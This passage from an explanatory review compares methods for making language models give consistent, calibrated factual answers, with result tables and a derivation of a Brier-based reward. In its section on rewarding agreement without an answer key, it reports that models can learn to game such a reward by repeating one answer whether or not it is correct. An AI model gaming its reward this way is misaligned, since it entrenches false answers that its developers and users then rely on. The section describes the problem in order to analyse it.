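| Measure | PopQA before | PopQA after | SimpleQuestions before | SimpleQuestions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on the rewordings | 14.3% | 17.0% | 21.2% | 26.4% |
| Right under every rewording | 3.8% | 8.1% | 6.1% | 16.9% |
| Right under at least one | 24.3% | 23.0% | 38.3% | 35.4% |

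The model became much more reliable on questions it could already answer under some wordings, but it showed no sign of having learned new facts. The pattern was the same when three other models reworded the test questions.

The small fall in the last row could mean that the model lost some facts, or only that it made fewer lucky guesses. If a model has a 5% chance of guessing right, it will be right at least once across eight wordings 34% of the time if it guesses independently each time, but only 5% of the time if it repeats its first guess. Whatever the cause, the share of PopQA questions with no right answer rose slightly, from 75.7% to 77.0%. Yu and colleagues do not report whether the wrong answers to those questions became more alike.

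They compared the fine-tuned model only with the original, so some of the improvement may come from practice at answering short factual questions. *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) also tested ordinary fine-tuning, without reworded questions. For the main method, GPT-4 reworded questions and chose an answer to each version from a list that included the correct one, and Llama 2 7B Chat was then fine-tuned on the results. People judged its answers to TruthfulQA questions held back from training. The original model was right 49.9% of the time, compared with 52.3% after ordinary fine-tuning and 53.1% after fine-tuning on the reworded questions. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore produced about three-quarters of the gain, much as in BERT.

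Consistency and accuracy can also move in opposite directions. Choi (2025), in *RoParQ*, trained three small models to restate a multiple-choice question, reword it and check that they would choose the same option. The table shows accuracy and its average spread (standard deviation) across three wordings of each question. The spread is calculated from Choi's consistency scores, and a smaller spread means more consistent results.

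| Model | General knowledge: accuracy | General knowledge: spread | Maths: accuracy | Maths: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.1% → 79.8% | 0.22 → 0.16 | 73.8% → 68.5% | 0.26 → 0.20 |
| Mistral 7B | 69.7% → 73.5% | 0.16 → 0.14 | 34.4% → 40.5% | 0.15 → 0.16 |
| Qwen3 4B | 80.2% → 82.1% | 0.14 → 0.13 | 94.2% → 95.1% | 0.04 → 0.03 |

Consistency and accuracy both improved in four of the six cases. In maths, Llama became more consistent but less accurate, while Mistral became more accurate but slightly less consistent.

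The general-knowledge results are close to a best case for Llama, because Choi kept only questions on which the untrained Llama was fully reliable under one or two of the three wordings. This left out questions that it got wrong under every wording, where greater consistency could not have helped.

### Rewarding agreement without an answer key

Some methods train the model without correct answers. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes sampling several solutions to each mathematics problem and rewarding the model for those that match the most common answer. Early on, this worked about as well as training on the true answers. But the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that performance can later collapse as the model learns to earn the reward by repeating the same answer, whether or not it is correct.

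*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that such a reward pushes the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right. If a model gives Yangon a probability of 0.5 and the correct answer, Naypyidaw, 0.3, training drives Naypyidaw towards zero. If Naypyidaw starts as the most likely answer, at 0.5, its probability rises towards 1 and sampled answers are correct more often. Greedy decoding gives the same answer before and after training in both cases.

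*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the most common answer is wrong much more often on harder problems, and that each round of training then makes the wrong answer more common. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) describes the question of when training without correct answers works as unsettled. All of this evidence concerns reasoning. The problem may be even worse for obscure facts, because a model can reach a mathematical result by several routes but usually can't work out a birthday by reasoning.

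Models that can consult documents are in a better position because the documents give them evidence that a closed-book question does not, although search can itself make answers vary. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) describes training that rewards each answer for resembling the answers to other wordings of the question. It reports that 3- and 8-billion-parameter models became more consistent without losing accuracy, even on tasks where training used no correct answers.

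### Compressing a model

Compression can also change consistency. Flouro and Chadwick compressed Qwen3-0.6B in stages, using a method that their company, SparseTech, is developing commercially. At each stage, they removed some parameters and then trained the rest by distillation. They expected this to remove redundant routes through the network, which they say cause the model to answer equivalent questions differently.

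In one test, the average share of rewordings that received the most common answer rose from 23.8% to 55.9% after 32% of the parameters were removed. At the other three levels of compression, it was between 46% and 52%. The paper's main text does not describe the prompts used in this test.

Two separate tests, with 50 prompts each, gave a different result. On arithmetic problems, the same measure barely changed, from 0.296 to 0.316. On factual questions, it fell from 0.440 to 0.232. The share of factual prompts on which fewer than half of the answers matched rose from 64% before compression to 90% afterwards.

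Average agreement on the factual prompts fell, so the compressed model's answers to most of them became more scattered. This is the opposite of Flouro and Chadwick's explanation, that the model collapsed onto stable wrong answers. They cite its repeated claim that the largest planet is the sun, and in that example agreement did rise, from 0.20 to 0.60. The fall in the average fits the earlier evidence that distillation weakens factual recall.

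The experiment can't show whether greater consistency made the model more accurate, because the main results don't include accuracy. It also can't separate the effect of removing parameters from that of the extra training. The compressed model predicted text better than the original, which suggests that the extra training mattered.

### Training a model to decline

Other methods leave wrong beliefs in place and teach the model to express doubt. R-Tuning, an early method of this kind, trains models to say "I don't know". In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, such training led the model to give fewer correct answers as well as fewer wrong ones.

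A model does not gain knowledge by declining to answer. *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) found that longer training with KnowRL, a reinforcement-learning method, made Qwen3-4B decline more questions without making it more accurate.

Training for abstention can greatly reduce scores on long answers, where a model may know some of the facts but not others. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, scored long answers on both the share of claims that web searches supported and the number of supported claims. The training lowered Qwen3-4B's score from 60.6 to 37.9 and Llama 3.1 8B's from 61.5 to 24.2. An answer with no supported claims scores zero, so part of the fall comes from refusals rather than extra false claims.

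Luo and colleagues' own method trains a model to label each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable, then omit the unreliable material from its answer or state it more cautiously. It raised the two scores to 63.2 and 71.8. The abstention results come from a comparison meant to show the advantages of this method, and a more cautious use of abstention might have done less harm.

### A reward for accurate confidence

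In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B-Instruct to state its confidence with each answer. They first put a confidence threshold in the prompt and penalised wrong answers accordingly, as Kalai and colleagues had proposed. Changing the threshold hardly affected how often the model answered.

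Their better method has the model state a confidence *p*, and assumes that a user will accept the answer only if *p* is at least some threshold *t*. An accepted answer earns 1 if right and −1 if wrong. A rejected one earns 2*t* − 1, so caution pays more when the threshold is high. With *y* equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

$$R = \int_0^p (2y-1)\,dt + \int_p^1 (2t-1)\,dt = 2py - p^2 = y - (p-y)^2$$

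The reward is one point for a right answer, minus the Brier penalty for inaccurate confidence. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% gives an average reward of 0.36, while stating 95% gives only 0.24. A wrong answer loses 0.90 points at 95% confidence and almost nothing at 5%.

Wu and colleagues trained the model only on mathematics. They then tested it on 100 very hard mathematics problems and, without further training, on the obscure facts in SimpleQA. The calibration error below is a smoothed version of the ECE.

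| Model | Maths: accuracy | Maths: error | Maths: AUROC | SimpleQA: accuracy | SimpleQA: error | SimpleQA: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 29.1% | 0.632 | 0.715 | 6.2% | 0.821 | 0.561 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 39.5% | 0.177 | 0.902 | 5.8% | 0.459 | 0.704 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.4% | 0.431 | 0.699 | 54.5% | 0.451 | 0.556 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.160 | 0.706 | 43.8% | 0.098 | 0.838 |

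In mathematics, the small model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than GPT-5's did. Most of its gain in accuracy probably came from training on the problems, since ordinary reinforcement learning on the same problems raised accuracy to 36.1%.

The skill carried over only partly to factual questions. On SimpleQA, the trained model had 5.8% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.459, which implies an average confidence of roughly 50%. Wu and colleagues describe this calibration as comparable to that of leading models, which is true of Gemini 2.5 Pro but not of Grok-4, which had an error of 0.307, or GPT-5, which did far better still. The trained model's Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.341, while a confidence of 6% for every answer would have scored about 0.055.

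Even so, the training would help a user. If the model withheld every answer below 50% confidence, it would answer 40–46% of the SimpleQA questions incorrectly, compared with 80–86% for the original model. These ranges follow from the published accuracy and the share of correct decisions to answer or abstain. The trained model still couldn't answer more than 5.8% of the questions correctly, because the training improved its confidence estimates but taught it no new facts.

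### Which errors each method can remove

The imaginary models from the Myanmar example show the danger of rewarding agreement alone. If training pushes Models C and D towards their most common answer, both will output Yangon every time, and Model D will lose its only right answer. A consistency check would flag both models before training but not afterwards.

| Type of error | Rewordings with correct answers | Reward for agreement alone | Training to show doubt |
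|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong under some wordings of a known fact | Can spread the right answer to other wordings | Helps if the right answer is the most common | May withhold right answers too |
| Varying guesses | Corrects them only if it teaches the fact | Turns most into stable errors | Can withhold many of them |
| Stable errors | Corrects them only if it teaches the fact | Reinforces them | Can withhold them if the model has some sign of doubt |

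Stated confidence has an advantage here, because a model can give the same answer every time and still report low confidence in it. Model B could keep answering "Yangon" but rate the answer at 30%. Wu and colleagues' reward would encourage this if the model could identify the kinds of question it often answers consistently but wrongly. Wu and colleagues did not test false beliefs separately. Popular myths may be the hardest case, since the model may have no internal signal that distinguishes them from well-known facts.
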